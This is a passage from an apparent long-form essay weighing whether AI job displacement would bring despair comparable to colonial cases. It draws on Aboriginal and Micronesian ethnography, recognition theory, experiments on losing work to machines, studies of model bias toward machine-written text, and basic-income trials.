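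He thinks Sharp misread both the totems and the anxiety. On his interpretation, a totem is a label for an event in a myth, and the myth justifies a clan's claim to its land, which foreign goods do not threaten. He attributes the strange behavior Sharp saw to uncertainty over how to get a regular supply of these goods, which people dealt with by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission in 1938.

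Most of the people at Edward River, where John Taylor did his follow-up, belonged to groups neighboring the Yir Yoront. The rest of the Yir Yoront lived at Kowanyama, an older mission 65 kilometers to the south that he did not study. Taylor argues that Sharp used "Yir Yoront" as shorthand for all the groups he had worked with, so Sharp's prediction should apply to them too. That seems fair, but the people most exposed to missionaries may have changed more.

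Edward River was also an unhappy place in 1988. John Taylor lists widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in killings. He does not try to explain these problems. The collapse of totemic beliefs cannot be the reason, because those beliefs had survived. Decades of rule by the church and then the Queensland government are a plausible cause. People there had their own explanation for the trouble with alcohol, which was "We don't have the story for that thing." On that view, their tradition as a whole still made sense to them but gave no guidance about one foreign substance.

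The steel axe is an imperfect parallel to AI because it made an old task easier but still needed a person to swing it. Sharp's example would be closer if the missions had handed out machines that cut the firewood, carried it home and lit the fire.

### Young men in Micronesia

After the Second World War, the United States administered most of the islands of Micronesia, in the western Pacific, as a Trust Territory. From the 1960s it paid for schools, clinics and government jobs there. Over the same peacetime years, suicide among young men rose sharply.

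The anthropologist Donald Rubinstein surveyed the islands of Micronesia between 1979 and 1981, using death certificates, hospital and police records and about 250 interviews. *Epidemic Suicide Among Micronesian Adolescents* (Rubinstein 1983) reports that the suicide rate among men rose about eightfold between the early 1960s and the late 1970s. The rates for young men were far above those in the United States.

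| Suicides per 100,000 men a year | Aged 15–19 | Aged 20–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Truk (now Chuuk), 1975–79 | 243 | 255 |
| Marshall Islands, 1975–79 | 158 | 174 |
| United States, 1978 | 12.8 | 27.4 |

These are small populations (Truk had 36,500 people in 1977), so a few deaths a year change the rates a lot. But the rise lasted too long to be chance. Francis X. Hezel, a Jesuit who had run a high school in Truk and first drew public attention to the deaths, calculated rates for men and women of all ages. In Truk the rate rose from 5.7 per 100,000 in 1964–67 to 38.8 in 1980–83, then fell to 28.3 in 1984–87.

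Most of these young men were not failing by modern standards. In *Love and Suffering*, Rubinstein (1995) reports that their schooling and employment were about average and that mental illness was evident in only about 6 percent of cases. Of 806 suicides between 1960 and 1993, only 10 had personal failure or money trouble as a main cause. The usual trigger was a family quarrel, often over something as small as a scolding or a few dollars that a father refused to give. The Chuukese word *amwuunumwuun* means the hurt withdrawal of someone who feels rejected by people he must love and obey, and islanders understood many of the deaths in these terms.

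Researchers disagree about why such quarrels became so dangerous. *Suicide in Micronesia and Samoa* (Rubinstein, 1992) compares three explanations. The first is Hezel's. Land used to belong to the lineage, and a boy's father shared authority over him with his mother's brothers, so a boy in trouble with one man could turn to another. When wages replaced land as the main resource, households became more separate, and fathers had to discipline their sons alone. The quarrels grew worse, and boys had nobody to mediate.

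Cluny and La'avasa Macpherson, who studied a similar rise in Western Samoa, proposed instead that schools and the media had raised young people's hopes while their chances of getting a good job or emigrating shrank. Later events in Micronesia tested this idea. From November 1986, an agreement with the United States let citizens of the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, which includes Truk, move freely to the US, and many young men found work in Guam and Hawaii. If blocked opportunities had been driving the deaths, the rate should have dropped, but it had begun to rise again by the mid-1980s and kept rising. The test is rough because other things were changing too, but it counts against the view that a lack of jobs was the main cause.

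Rubinstein favors a third explanation, based on changes in young men's lives. In Truk a boy left home at puberty, because custom required brothers and sisters to keep their distance. He slept in the lineage's men's house and worked under its senior men, who needed him to fish, plant gardens and repair canoes. This work let him feed himself and show others that he was competent. The men's houses had largely disappeared by the end of the war, and wages and store food then reduced the need for young men's work. Boys who would once have left now stayed at home for years as dependents of fathers who had grown up differently.

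This account fits several facts. The first boys born after the war reached puberty in the mid-1960s, when suicides began to rise. Young women kept their place and their work in the household, and few of them killed themselves. Over the whole period, 13 men killed themselves for every woman, compared with about 6 in the small number of cases known from before 1960. Suicide was rarest on remote islands where people still lived by fishing and gardening, and most common in villages within commuting distance of the towns. Rates were lower in the towns themselves, where Rubinstein suggests young men had found substitutes for the men's house in basketball courts, pool halls and drinking circles. If so, a role that nobody strictly needs may protect people to some extent, as Lederman hopes artificial projects would, but this is a guess based on how suicide rates varied by place.

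Other facts do not fit this explanation. Palau also lost its men's houses, but its suicide rate, though moderately high, stayed fairly stable. The Marshall Islands never had lineage meetinghouses, yet their suicide rates were among the highest, and jealousy between lovers was a more common trigger there than quarrels with parents. Rubinstein also admits that older descriptions do not show how much security young men got from the men's house. Coulter (2022), in *Adolescent Suicide in the Federated States of Micronesia*, notes that a later researcher, Edward Lowe, found no support for the idea that social disintegration caused the suicides.

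Some of the rise may have come from suicides prompting more suicides. On Ebeye, a crowded island in the Marshalls that housed workers for an American missile range, Rubinstein found one suicide in the twelve years before a well-known man killed himself in 1967. About 25 followed over the next twelve years, often in clusters. Boys described dreams in which the dead man called to them. Once a community sees suicide as an answer to a certain kind of trouble, the number of deaths no longer measures how bad the trouble is.

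Rubinstein expected suicide rates to fall as the first postwar boys became parents who understood their own sons better. The rates fell in the early 1980s but reached new highs by 1990. In 2017 Hezel still described suicide as a major cause of death among males under 25, although Coulter reports that his figures for 2007 to 2015 show a decline in the two youngest groups of men. If AI displacement worked the same way, the grandchildren might not adapt as quickly as vishalblog expects.

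### How far the forecast survives

Neither case is free of violence. Queensland and the church governed the people of Edward River and suppressed some of their funeral customs. In Micronesia, the Japanese occupation took men away for forced labor, and the war ended institutions that had already weakened. The boys who died after 1960 had not lived through this, but they grew up without the men's houses because of it. A peaceful economy then gave them nothing equivalent. The two cases are therefore evidence of what happens when nothing replaces a lost role, but they can't show that prosperity alone would have destroyed the role.

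The Micronesian deaths also don't amount to cultural devastation in Lear's sense. The young men still cared intensely about their parents' love, and their families knew what it meant when they withdrew. Many of them had lost something narrower, a stage of life in which other people needed them. The people of Edward River had kept their beliefs and were in serious trouble anyway. In both places, people's distress was a poor guide to whether their ideas still made sense, as one would expect from Lear's answer to Dreyfus.

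The absence of violence makes despair less likely under AI displacement. Bereavement, terror and the loss of parents can each cause despair on their own, and a peaceful transition would not bring them. The forecast of despair therefore loses much of the support it draws from the worst colonial cases, where all these causes were present. It keeps some support from Micronesia, where the danger was concentrated among men between 15 and 24, who should have been taking up adult work. Older men had lost much of the same lineage life, but they already had households of their own. If AI systems took over most work, people who had not yet started working would be a more urgent concern than experienced workers.

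## Loss without contempt

Many of the young men who killed themselves in Truk had just been scolded by a father whose approval they needed. Colonial rule gave the disapproval of strangers a similar power. For generations, officials, teachers and missionaries told conquered peoples that they were inferior, and some came to believe it. An AI system that takes over someone's work probably has no opinion of her, so AI displacement might lack this cause of despair.

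### How people come to share a low opinion of themselves

Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), published fifteen years before he reviewed Lear's book, that people work out who they are in exchange with others, and partly from the picture of themselves that others show them. He therefore considers recognition, or being treated as a person or people of equal worth, a need and not just a courtesy. If a society keeps showing some of its members a demeaning picture of themselves, they may adopt it and then fail to take up opportunities even after the legal barriers have gone. Taylor applies this to women, to Black people and to the peoples whom Europeans conquered after 1492.

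He drew partly on Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who grew up in Martinique under French colonial rule. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon describes schoolchildren there who learned about "our ancestors, the Gauls" and sided with the white explorers in adventure stories with black villains. They learned to look down on their own Creole, and a man who came home from Paris with a good French accent gained standing. Many Martinicans found out only in France that white people counted them as black. Fanon recounts how his education made no difference to a small boy who saw him and told his mother that he was frightened.

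Fanon thought that a feeling of inferiority starts with real economic inferiority, which people then internalize, so insults alone could not produce it. AI displacement could make people economically inferior without anyone insulting them.

Colonial governments built contempt for Indigenous peoples into their laws and schools. Canada's Indian Act of 1876 defined a "person" as an individual other than an Indian. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879, said that schools should kill the Indian in a student to save the man. Pratt saw himself as a friend of Native people. He believed that their children could equal white children if they gave up everything their families had taught them.

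Not everyone accepted the colonizers' low opinion of them. Plenty Coups complained to Linderman that white men broke the laws they made for everybody and traded the whisky they told the Crow not to drink. He judged the newcomers by his own standards and thought they fell short. Yet he also said that the hearts of his people fell to the ground, so the Crow's loss of meaning does not seem to have required them to think less of themselves. The bison study by Feir and colleagues supports this indirectly, since federal officials looked down on all the Native nations in the comparison, not only those that did worse.

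Contempt can also give people a reason to discount a negative judgment. In *Social Stigma* (1991), the psychologist Jennifer Crocker and colleagues gave Black American students favorable or unfavorable feedback from a white student. Unfavorable feedback hurt their self-esteem less when they believed the evaluator could see them, since they could attribute it to prejudice. A translator who loses to a machine in a blind test can't protect her self-esteem this way.

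### Losing a job to a robot

Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested whether it matters to people who or what replaces them at work. Their 11 scenario studies and surveys, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, covered about 2,000 people in Europe and North America. According to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), participants read about a firm that wanted to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge as outsiders and others to imagine that their own job was at stake.

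*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 percent of people considering someone else's job loss preferred a human replacement, compared with only 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own job. Sadness, anger and frustration followed the same pattern, and participants rated robots as less threatening to their identity. *New Study Explores Whether Would We Rather Lose Our Jobs to Robots* (apicciano) cites Granulo's explanation, from a Huffington Post interview, that people find it much harder to compare themselves with a robot. Someone who loses out to a colleague asks why the colleague is better.

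*Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), a statement from Granulo's university, TUM, reports that the researchers also observed these effects among people who had recently become unemployed, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of imagined scenarios. Participants also felt less threatened even by a human successor if that person relied on AI or similar technology. That situation is closer to what happens in offices now, where a firm often keeps one employee with AI tools and lets another go.

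However, the same participants thought that robots were the greater threat to their future. Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realize the gap between themselves and a robot may be permanent. In the scenarios, the self-threat outweighed this worry, but participants could assume that other firms were still hiring. In AI displacement, other firms would not be hiring, and worry about the future could outweigh the self-threat.

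Later experiments on related questions have mostly found that a machine's verdict hurts people's self-respect less than a person's does. Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier compared applicants who received an online job rejection from a person with others who received one from an algorithm. The abstract of *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (Universität Bielefeld, 2026) reports no significant difference in how the two groups felt immediately afterwards. But the applicants rejected by a person brooded more and blamed themselves more, by about half a standard deviation in each case. They tended to conclude that they were worse than the other candidates, while those rejected by the algorithm more often assumed that a different task would suit them better.

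Losing a job to a machine seems to hurt people differently. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* reports five experiments with 850 participants, in which losing a job to another person threatened people's sense of belonging, while losing it to AI threatened their sense of control. The researchers inferred part of this from participants' later choices. Of those who lost out to AI, 41.8 percent chose products with large logos, compared with 23.9 percent of those who lost out to humans. The second group gave more to charity. Choosing a large logo is an indirect sign of powerlessness, but the result fits Puntoni's remark. People don't take the machine's success as a personal defeat, but they don't see what they could do about it.

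### When the machine is better

People in these experiments may be protected by their low opinion of AI rather than by the machine's lack of contempt, which would be less reassuring. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures and told some of them that AI had made the work and others that a person had. Across 11 experiments with 6,801 people, those who believed AI had made the work felt more confident about their own creative ability, although the work was identical. The effect appeared for good work as well as bad, because people compared themselves with their general idea of AI as uncreative. It weakened in fact-based tasks, where they already thought AI was their equal or better.

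If that explanation is right, the protection should shrink as people's opinion of AI rises. *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, by Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, gives some idea of what happens then. In the experiment, 60 participants from a student pool competed with a robot arm for small cash prizes. Both sides counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the matching bin. The researchers varied the robot's speed at random over ten two-minute rounds. The better the robot did, the less confident participants were in their own ability at the task, and they also worked slightly less hard. This happened even though the robot's speed was no evidence of their ability, and few people are likely to take much pride in counting Gs. The experiment had no human opponent, so it can't show whether losing to a fast person would have been worse.

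Other findings also count against a general rule that machines threaten our self-image less than people do. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), when people had asked for help, they found it more threatening to their self-image if it came from AI than from a person. The effect was small, explaining about 2 percent of the variance. The suggested reason is that people who accept a colleague's help expect to return the favor, which they can't do for a machine. Displacement by AI would consist largely of help that people ask for.

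People also sometimes see ill will where there is none. *Emotionless competition at work*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes people who lost to an AI at poker and then trusted it less in an unrelated task. They doubted its goodwill, its integrity and even its competence. The more a machine resembles a person, the more readily people compare themselves with it. Wang, Kim and Kim (2025) report that human-like robots made employees see them as competitors and feel less secure in their jobs. Granulo's participants in 2019 were picturing robots and software that were clearly unlike human colleagues. The AI systems of 2026 hold conversations, take instructions by voice and explain their reasoning, so his result may already overstate the protection.

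### Shame before machines

The philosopher Günther Anders thought that machines could make people feel humiliated even when no one despised them. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he describes visiting an exhibition of machines in California in 1942 with a friend he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of his clumsy body beside such precise instruments, and of having been born rather than designed down to the last part, as the machines were. He called this Promethean shame.

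Anders's evidence is one man's posture, and the explanation is his own. But the students who lost confidence to a robot arm give that explanation some support, as does a student writing in Tech Policy Press' *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, who says the speed at which AI models produce code leaves them "feeling empty and mindless, completely outclassed." None of these people had to believe that a machine despised them, because they were measuring themselves by a standard that the machine met better. That is easy to do if you have always valued yourself for being quick or exact.

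HackerNoon's *The True Danger of AI* says that the most skilled members of colonized societies lost confidence when new technology outdid them. In its account, a teenager with a scoped rifle suddenly outclassed the tribe's best hunter, and antibiotics and surgery surpassed the shaman's rituals. Suicide, addiction and falling birth rates followed, it says. The essay claims that historians and anthropologists have documented this pattern repeatedly, but names none of them.

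This is weak history. The Plains peoples got horses from the Spanish and guns from European traders, and both were far better than what they had before. The Crow did not lose heart, and made capturing horses and guns a way of counting coup. The best hunter could also get a rifle, and he would still have known where the animals were. Healers did lose standing in many places, but missionaries were also denouncing them as frauds or servants of the devil at the time, so nobody can attribute the loss to better medicine alone. HackerNoon's claim that loss of purpose came before the fall in population does not fit the Crow either, since the smallpox came a generation before the buffalo disappeared.

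The horse and the rifle suggest why people can admire a superior tool without shame. Both still needed a person to use them, as Sharp's steel axe did, and people won honor through their skill with them. The HackerNoon article may be more accurate about the future than about the past, but if so, the colonial cases cannot be evidence for its claim about the future.

### Contempt from other people

Even if machines feel no contempt, the people who own them and decide where to use them may. apicciano mentions a report by the think tank New America, based on 40 interviews with grocery, food, retail and administrative workers who had seen automation first-hand. They saw it as their managers' choice. A cashier may not feel insulted by a self-checkout machine but still mind that her employer preferred it to her.

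Some companies advertise this preference. Artisan AI, a San Francisco startup, promoted its AI sales agent with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans." The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* warns firms that such claims can make consumers see AI as a threat to humanity, think worse of the brand and boycott it. Many people still reject the slogan's picture of them. Taylor's theory would predict harm later if children saw that picture everywhere and their parents had stopped objecting.

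A few influential people welcome humanity's replacement. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. The Point's editors write that for founders who applaud a merger of man and machine, "humanity itself is the primitive tribe."

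That comparison is partly unfair. Someone who hopes that AI will succeed us may feel about it as parents do about gifted children, without thinking any less of people now alive. But other arguments for replacement do rest on a low opinion of human beings. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that much of their social circle thinks humanity should consider making itself extinct, because human lives contain more suffering than pleasure and people harm animals so much. Another commenter in the thread asks why wanting to replace everyone with computers sounds more respectable than wanting to replace the people of one country. Part of the answer may be that the speaker is also human and would lose as much as the listener, whereas Pratt never proposed to give up his own language.

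Anonymous comments can't show how common such views are. Taylor's mechanism depends less on how many people hold a demeaning view than on whether those people have authority, as teachers and officials did in the colonies. The heads of AI companies have more authority than bloggers, and if AI systems end up teaching most children, the people who train those systems will have even more.

AI models could also pass on existing contempt, because they learn from human writing, some of which is prejudiced. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models reproduce human biases, often in exaggerated form, and that training them to match human preferences may spread bias further. A descendant of Carlisle's students could encounter Pratt's opinions in a model's output, even though the model holds no opinions.

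### Unequal treatment without an attitude

Laurito, Davis and colleagues, who include Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tested for another kind of unfairness in *AI-AI Bias* (2024). They asked language models to choose between items, such as products or scientific papers, where a person had described one and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had described the other. The models mostly favored the items with machine-written descriptions. Because those descriptions might simply have been better, the researchers also asked human assistants to choose without knowing who had written what. They counted a preference as bias only where the models favored machine text more often than the humans did.

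On this measure the models were biased. Laurito and colleagues warn that even moderate discrimination of this kind could put human workers at a systematic disadvantage once AI systems make many hiring and purchasing decisions.

The finding depends on taking the human assistants' judgments as the standard of quality. If models notice merits that hurried readers miss, part of the "bias" is good judgment. The researchers discuss the choice of datasets and human judges in a published reply to a critical letter. The models that wrote the texts are also several generations old.

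Researchers disagree about whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites evidence that they do, even when human readers find the quality equal. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes the results of Laurito and colleagues and finds no detectable preference for a model's own text. In that experiment, at least, the models' choices seemed to reflect a shared, learned taste in style more than favoritism toward their own group.

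Canada's Indian Act excluded people on purpose, while a hiring system that prefers machine-written letters excludes a job applicant without anyone intending it. The difference is slight for her, because she doesn't get the job in either case. She can have a model rewrite her letter, much as the Martinicans Frantz Fanon described acquired a Paris accent. They came to hear their own speech as inferior, and she may come to feel the same about her own sentences, although nobody has told her that they are bad.

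### Indifference

A person can go unrecognized without being despised, and contempt at least involves attention. Colonizers wanted land, labor or converts, and the Carlisle school tried to make Native children like white people. Fanon observed that the colonial master, unlike Hegel's, wants work from the slave, not recognition. An economy run by AI systems might need neither people's work nor their recognition. This is the psychological side of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about institutions that no longer depend on people.

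Indifference is also harder to fight than contempt. Plenty Coups could argue his case in Washington because officials there had a view of his people that he could try to change, and some of them cared about looking just. Colonized and enslaved peoples have often turned their rulers' professed principles against them. If a model passes over an applicant because of her prose style, she has nobody to shame unless she can find the people who chose the model.

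Some experimental evidence suggests that being ignored by a machine hurts. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How Low Can You Go?*, had people play a ball-tossing computer game and arranged for some of them to stop receiving the ball. Those players reported less belonging, control and self-esteem, and a weaker sense that their existence was meaningful. It made little difference whether they believed the other players were people or a computer program. The experiment measured a passing mood after a brief game, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of neglect. But it shows that people can react to exclusion without supposing anyone dislikes them.

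Present AI systems hardly seem indifferent, since they are courteous, patient and free with praise. Taylor's essay gives a reason to doubt that this will help much. Writing about demands that universities honor the works of every culture, he argues that people are owed a serious and open-minded hearing, but that a favorable verdict given on demand is worthless and even condescending. By this reasoning, a chatbot that admires every poem does not give the poet recognition. Recognition would still have to come from other people. AI displacement would not stop them from giving it, but it could remove the occasions when they now do, such as when a colleague respects a job done well.

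The absence of contempt makes despair only somewhat less likely. People who lose out to a machine seem to blame themselves less, and nobody would be teaching them from childhood that they belong to a lesser people. But this advantage is greatest while AI still seems alien or second-rate. It also does nothing about the kind of loss Plenty Coups described, which he suffered without ever thinking himself inferior. And it could disappear if those who run schools and companies begin to treat human effort as a poor substitute for the machine's. A teacher can convey that without despising anyone, for instance by no longer bothering to correct a child's essay.

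## Loss without poverty or dispossession

After the buffalo disappeared, the Crow ate what the government gave them, and officials who despised their customs could withhold it. People who lose their work to AI might be treated far better. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone a generous income, they could still eat well, keep their houses and travel. How much this would protect them from despair depends on whether colonized peoples despaired mainly because they lost their food or because of what else they lost.

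### Food, land and being a provider

Colonization usually deprived people of the food and goods they lived on and the land where they practiced their way of life. At the same time, many adults, especially men, lost the role of provider because their families no longer ate what they caught or grew.

Money can almost completely replace a lost subsistence, but it is a poor replacement for a lost place. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the government owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills of South Dakota. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth more than a billion dollars with interest, because they want the hills back.

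AI displacement would not have to take anyone's land, at least at first. If John Taylor was right that the totems at Edward River survived because they were tied to land, people who keep their land may keep more of their way of life than the Crow did. This would help less for an accountant in Chicago, whose way of life does not depend on a particular place.

Cash transfers would not replace the role of provider, since a father who gets the same monthly payment as his grown son isn't supporting him. The young men of Truk had enough food from the store, but their families no longer needed them to fish. In the colonial cases, people usually lost this role along with their food or land. Experiments can separate the loss of the role from the loss of income, but only on a small scale.

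### The same money with and without a job

Social scientists have suspected since the 1930s that work gives people more than a wage. After the factory closed in the Austrian town of Marienthal, a woman who had lost her job there told researchers she wanted it back, and "not only for the money." But people who lose their jobs also lose income, and they may differ from people who keep theirs.

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, avoided both problems with an experiment among the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. About 780,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in late 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing. They live in crowded camps on rations, and the law bars them from formal jobs. The researchers recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned each of their camp blocks to one of three groups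 for eight weeks.

People in the control group received about $0.60 a week for answering short surveys. A second group received about $5.30 a week for the same surveys, enough to at least double what a person could consume. The third group earned the same $5.30 by working about three days a week. Four times a day, for a total of about two and a half hours, they walked around their block and marked on a picture sheet what 15 neighbors were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. The researchers told them that aid organizations would use the information to plan services.

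Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Work raised this index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06 units, too little to distinguish from chance, though cash did raise life satisfaction. Work reduced depression severity by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average). For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

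The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. After the eight weeks, about 70 percent were willing to work another week for nothing. Most of these chose the unpaid work over $2.50 for answering a brief survey. This last group is 55 percent of the workers in one passage of the paper and 66 percent in another.

The researchers could only guess at what made the difference. Giving some workers a calendar of their workdays did not help, and neither did a certificate that might have impressed later employers. People who had been the most idle before the experiment gained no more than others, so relief from boredom probably does not explain the gains. The best clue came from asking participants to rank their own value to their family, with 10 representing the person who brought the most. Men who worked ranked themselves higher than before, while men who only received cash ranked themselves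 lower. Women ranked themselves higher either way. For men, at least, the role of provider seems to have mattered more than the income, although the estimate of the harm from cash is imprecise.

The experiment gives mixed evidence for optimism about a world without necessary work. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized a similar activity themselves but did not, which counts against Lederman's hope that artificial projects can replace service. But the experiment also supports Altman's view that "fake" jobs can satisfy people, because researchers invented this job and it still raised the workers' spirits. The workers believed that somebody wanted the tallies, though. The benefit might have disappeared if they had learned that a camera was already counting their neighbors more accurately. The experiment did not test that situation, which is the one AI displacement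 would create.

The refugees also differ from most people whom AI might displace. They were very poor, had recently survived mass killing, and lived in a camp where hardly anyone is allowed to work, so they were lucky to get any job. The task was light, the employer was kind, and the work lasted only eight weeks. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against applying its numbers to other settings.

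### Casino payments to the Cherokee

The Eastern Cherokee of North Carolina descend mostly from people who escaped the forced removals of the 1830s. In 1996 the tribe opened a casino on its land and began paying every member a share of the profits, whatever their age or work status. The payments averaged at least $5,000 a year per person. Researchers had already spent four years assessing the mental health of 1,420 local children, about a quarter of whom were American Indian, so they could compare the same children before and after the payments began.

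Costello, Compton and colleagues (2003), in *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology*, reported that the casino payments moved 14 percent of families out of poverty. Before the casino opened, the children in these families had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.75 among children who had never been poor. After their families left poverty, their average fell to 2.90, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of such programs. Children whose families stayed poor did not improve. Only behavioral symptoms, such as breaking rules or defying adults, declined, while anxiety and depression did not change.

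Duke Health's *Relief of Poverty Linked to Improvement in Some Childhood Psychiatric Symptoms* (2003) mentions in passing that extra income had no effect on the symptoms of children whose families had never been poor. This may be the most useful finding for an AI economy. Money seems to have helped by ending poverty, perhaps because parents felt less pressed for time and supervised their teenagers more closely.

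The long-term results are more encouraging. For *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,266 of the participants at 25 and 30. After adjusting for differences that existed before the casino opened, they found that the Cherokee participants had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety and about half as many symptoms of depression as their non-Indian neighbors. Early studies of a cash payment can apparently miss benefits that take twenty years to appear.

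It is less clear that the payments caused these benefits. The tribe spent the other half of its casino proceeds on the community, including health care and housing, which may also have helped. Copeland and colleagues credit the payments because the benefits were larger where families had received more money for longer. But they counted the non-Indian neighbors as having received nothing, so part of this pattern is just the difference between the two groups.

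The Cherokee case also can't show what happens when work disappears. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review of research on social causes of depression, notes that the casino brought paid jobs as well as payments. Parents did not cut their working hours, so families gained money and kept their role as workers. The money also came from a business their own nation owned.

### Cash for people who keep their jobs

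Two recent trials gave similar sums to adults in rich countries and got different results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people in Germany who received 1,200 euros a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone on below-average incomes when the trial began. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others who received $50 a month.

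| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in household income | 46 to 110 percent | About 40 percent |
| Wellbeing | Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and purpose in life by 0.25 | Higher in the first year, then no different from the control group |
| After the payments ended | Nearly all of the gain remained 18 months later | |
| Paid work | Recipients did not leave the labor force | Participation fell by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week |
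| Use of time | 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and more sleep | Mostly more leisure, with no measurable change in childcare, exercise or self-improvement |

The German result on purpose in life is the strongest evidence that money without conditions does not have to make people feel useless. Recipients also saved about a third of the payments and gave 7 to 8 percent away. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments did less because they went to households averaging three people, which left each recipient with less money and less say over it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. They add that the American sample was poorer, so if money simply mattered most to the poorest, the American payments should have done more.

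A simpler reason for caution about the German trial is that its participants came from more than two million people who signed up, and people who volunteer for a basic income probably already have plans for using one. The treatment group was also small, at 107 people.

Both trials share a limit as evidence about AI displacement. The German recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week, according to the German broadcaster DW, and more of them changed jobs than in the control group. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the gains, because a job provides structure, company and status. Their recipients could leave a bad job for a better one, but a monthly payment does not give that freedom to someone no employer will hire.

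### Noel Pearson's case against welfare income

Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer from Hope Vale on Cape York, thinks that income without a role can be harmful. In *Our Right to Take Responsibility* (2000), he argued that welfare had damaged Cape York's Aboriginal communities in a way that earlier oppression had not. Under the missions and on the cattle stations, his people had endured discrimination and miserable wages, but they had worked and their families had held together. After equal wages came to the cattle industry in the late 1960s, many stations stopped employing Aboriginal stockmen, and government payments replaced their wages.

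Pearson called these payments passive welfare, because nobody expected anything in return. He argued that in a hunting or market economy, people learn responsibility by doing something for themselves or others to get what they need, and that passive welfare breaks the connection between what they do and what they get. He also thought it corrupted older obligations, with drinkers using their relatives' duty to share to get money for alcohol. He wanted the state to attach duties to the payments. From 2008 a commission in four Cape York communities could take control of part of a person's welfare income if, for instance, their children missed school.

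Jon Altman, an economist and anthropologist who worked with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, disputed the idea that people on welfare payments were idle. In remote places with few employers, many people hunted, fished, made art and looked after their land, and he saw the payments as support for this useful work, which the market did not reward. Other critics said that Pearson blamed welfare for damage that the seizure of land and decades of official control had done. Alcohol is another possible explanation for the damage, and Pearson himself came to treat addiction as a cause in its own right.

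The Cherokee payments count against the simplest version of Pearson's argument, because they had no conditions and children's behavior improved. He could reply, correctly, that Cherokee parents still worked, and that he has always objected to income that replaces work. The Rohingya experiment gives him some support, since cash alone did little for men, but it does not show that cash makes people irresponsible. Altman's point matters more for AI displacement, because it suggests that people on transfers can keep a role if their community has one to offer. On Cape York, people still hunt to feed relatives, but it is less obvious what role a suburb would offer.

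### A household that nobody needs

Suppose a bookkeeper and a delivery driver live with their 14-year-old son on $60,000 a year. AI systems take over both jobs, and the state starts paying the family $120,000 a year. No employer wants either parent, and machines also do volunteer work better than they can. No study has tested a case like this, but existing studies each give some reason to expect a particular outcome.

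| Evidence | What to expect for the household | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rohingya camp | The parents feel little better than before, and worse than if they had earned the money; the father gains least | Eight weeks, among people who had no job to lose |
| Cherokee payments | Little change if the family was comfortable; if it was poor, the son gets into less trouble and may be less anxious as an adult | Parents kept working, and the casino created jobs |
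| American trial | A better first year, then a return to normal, with more leisure | Income rose by less, and most people barely changed their hours |
| German trial | More sense of purpose, more sleep and more time with friends, for years | Recipients began the trial living alone, and they kept working about full time |
| Pearson on Cape York | Boredom and drinking, and a son who never learns to be responsible for anyone | Poor, remote communities with a long history of official control |

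These results shouldn't be added up, for example by subtracting the difference between work and cash in the camp from the German gain, because the studies used different measures on very different people. Lottery winners look like a closer match because they can stop working if they want to, but Bohmann and colleagues report conflicting findings from studies of their mental health. A winner who quits also does so by choice, unlike the bookkeeper.

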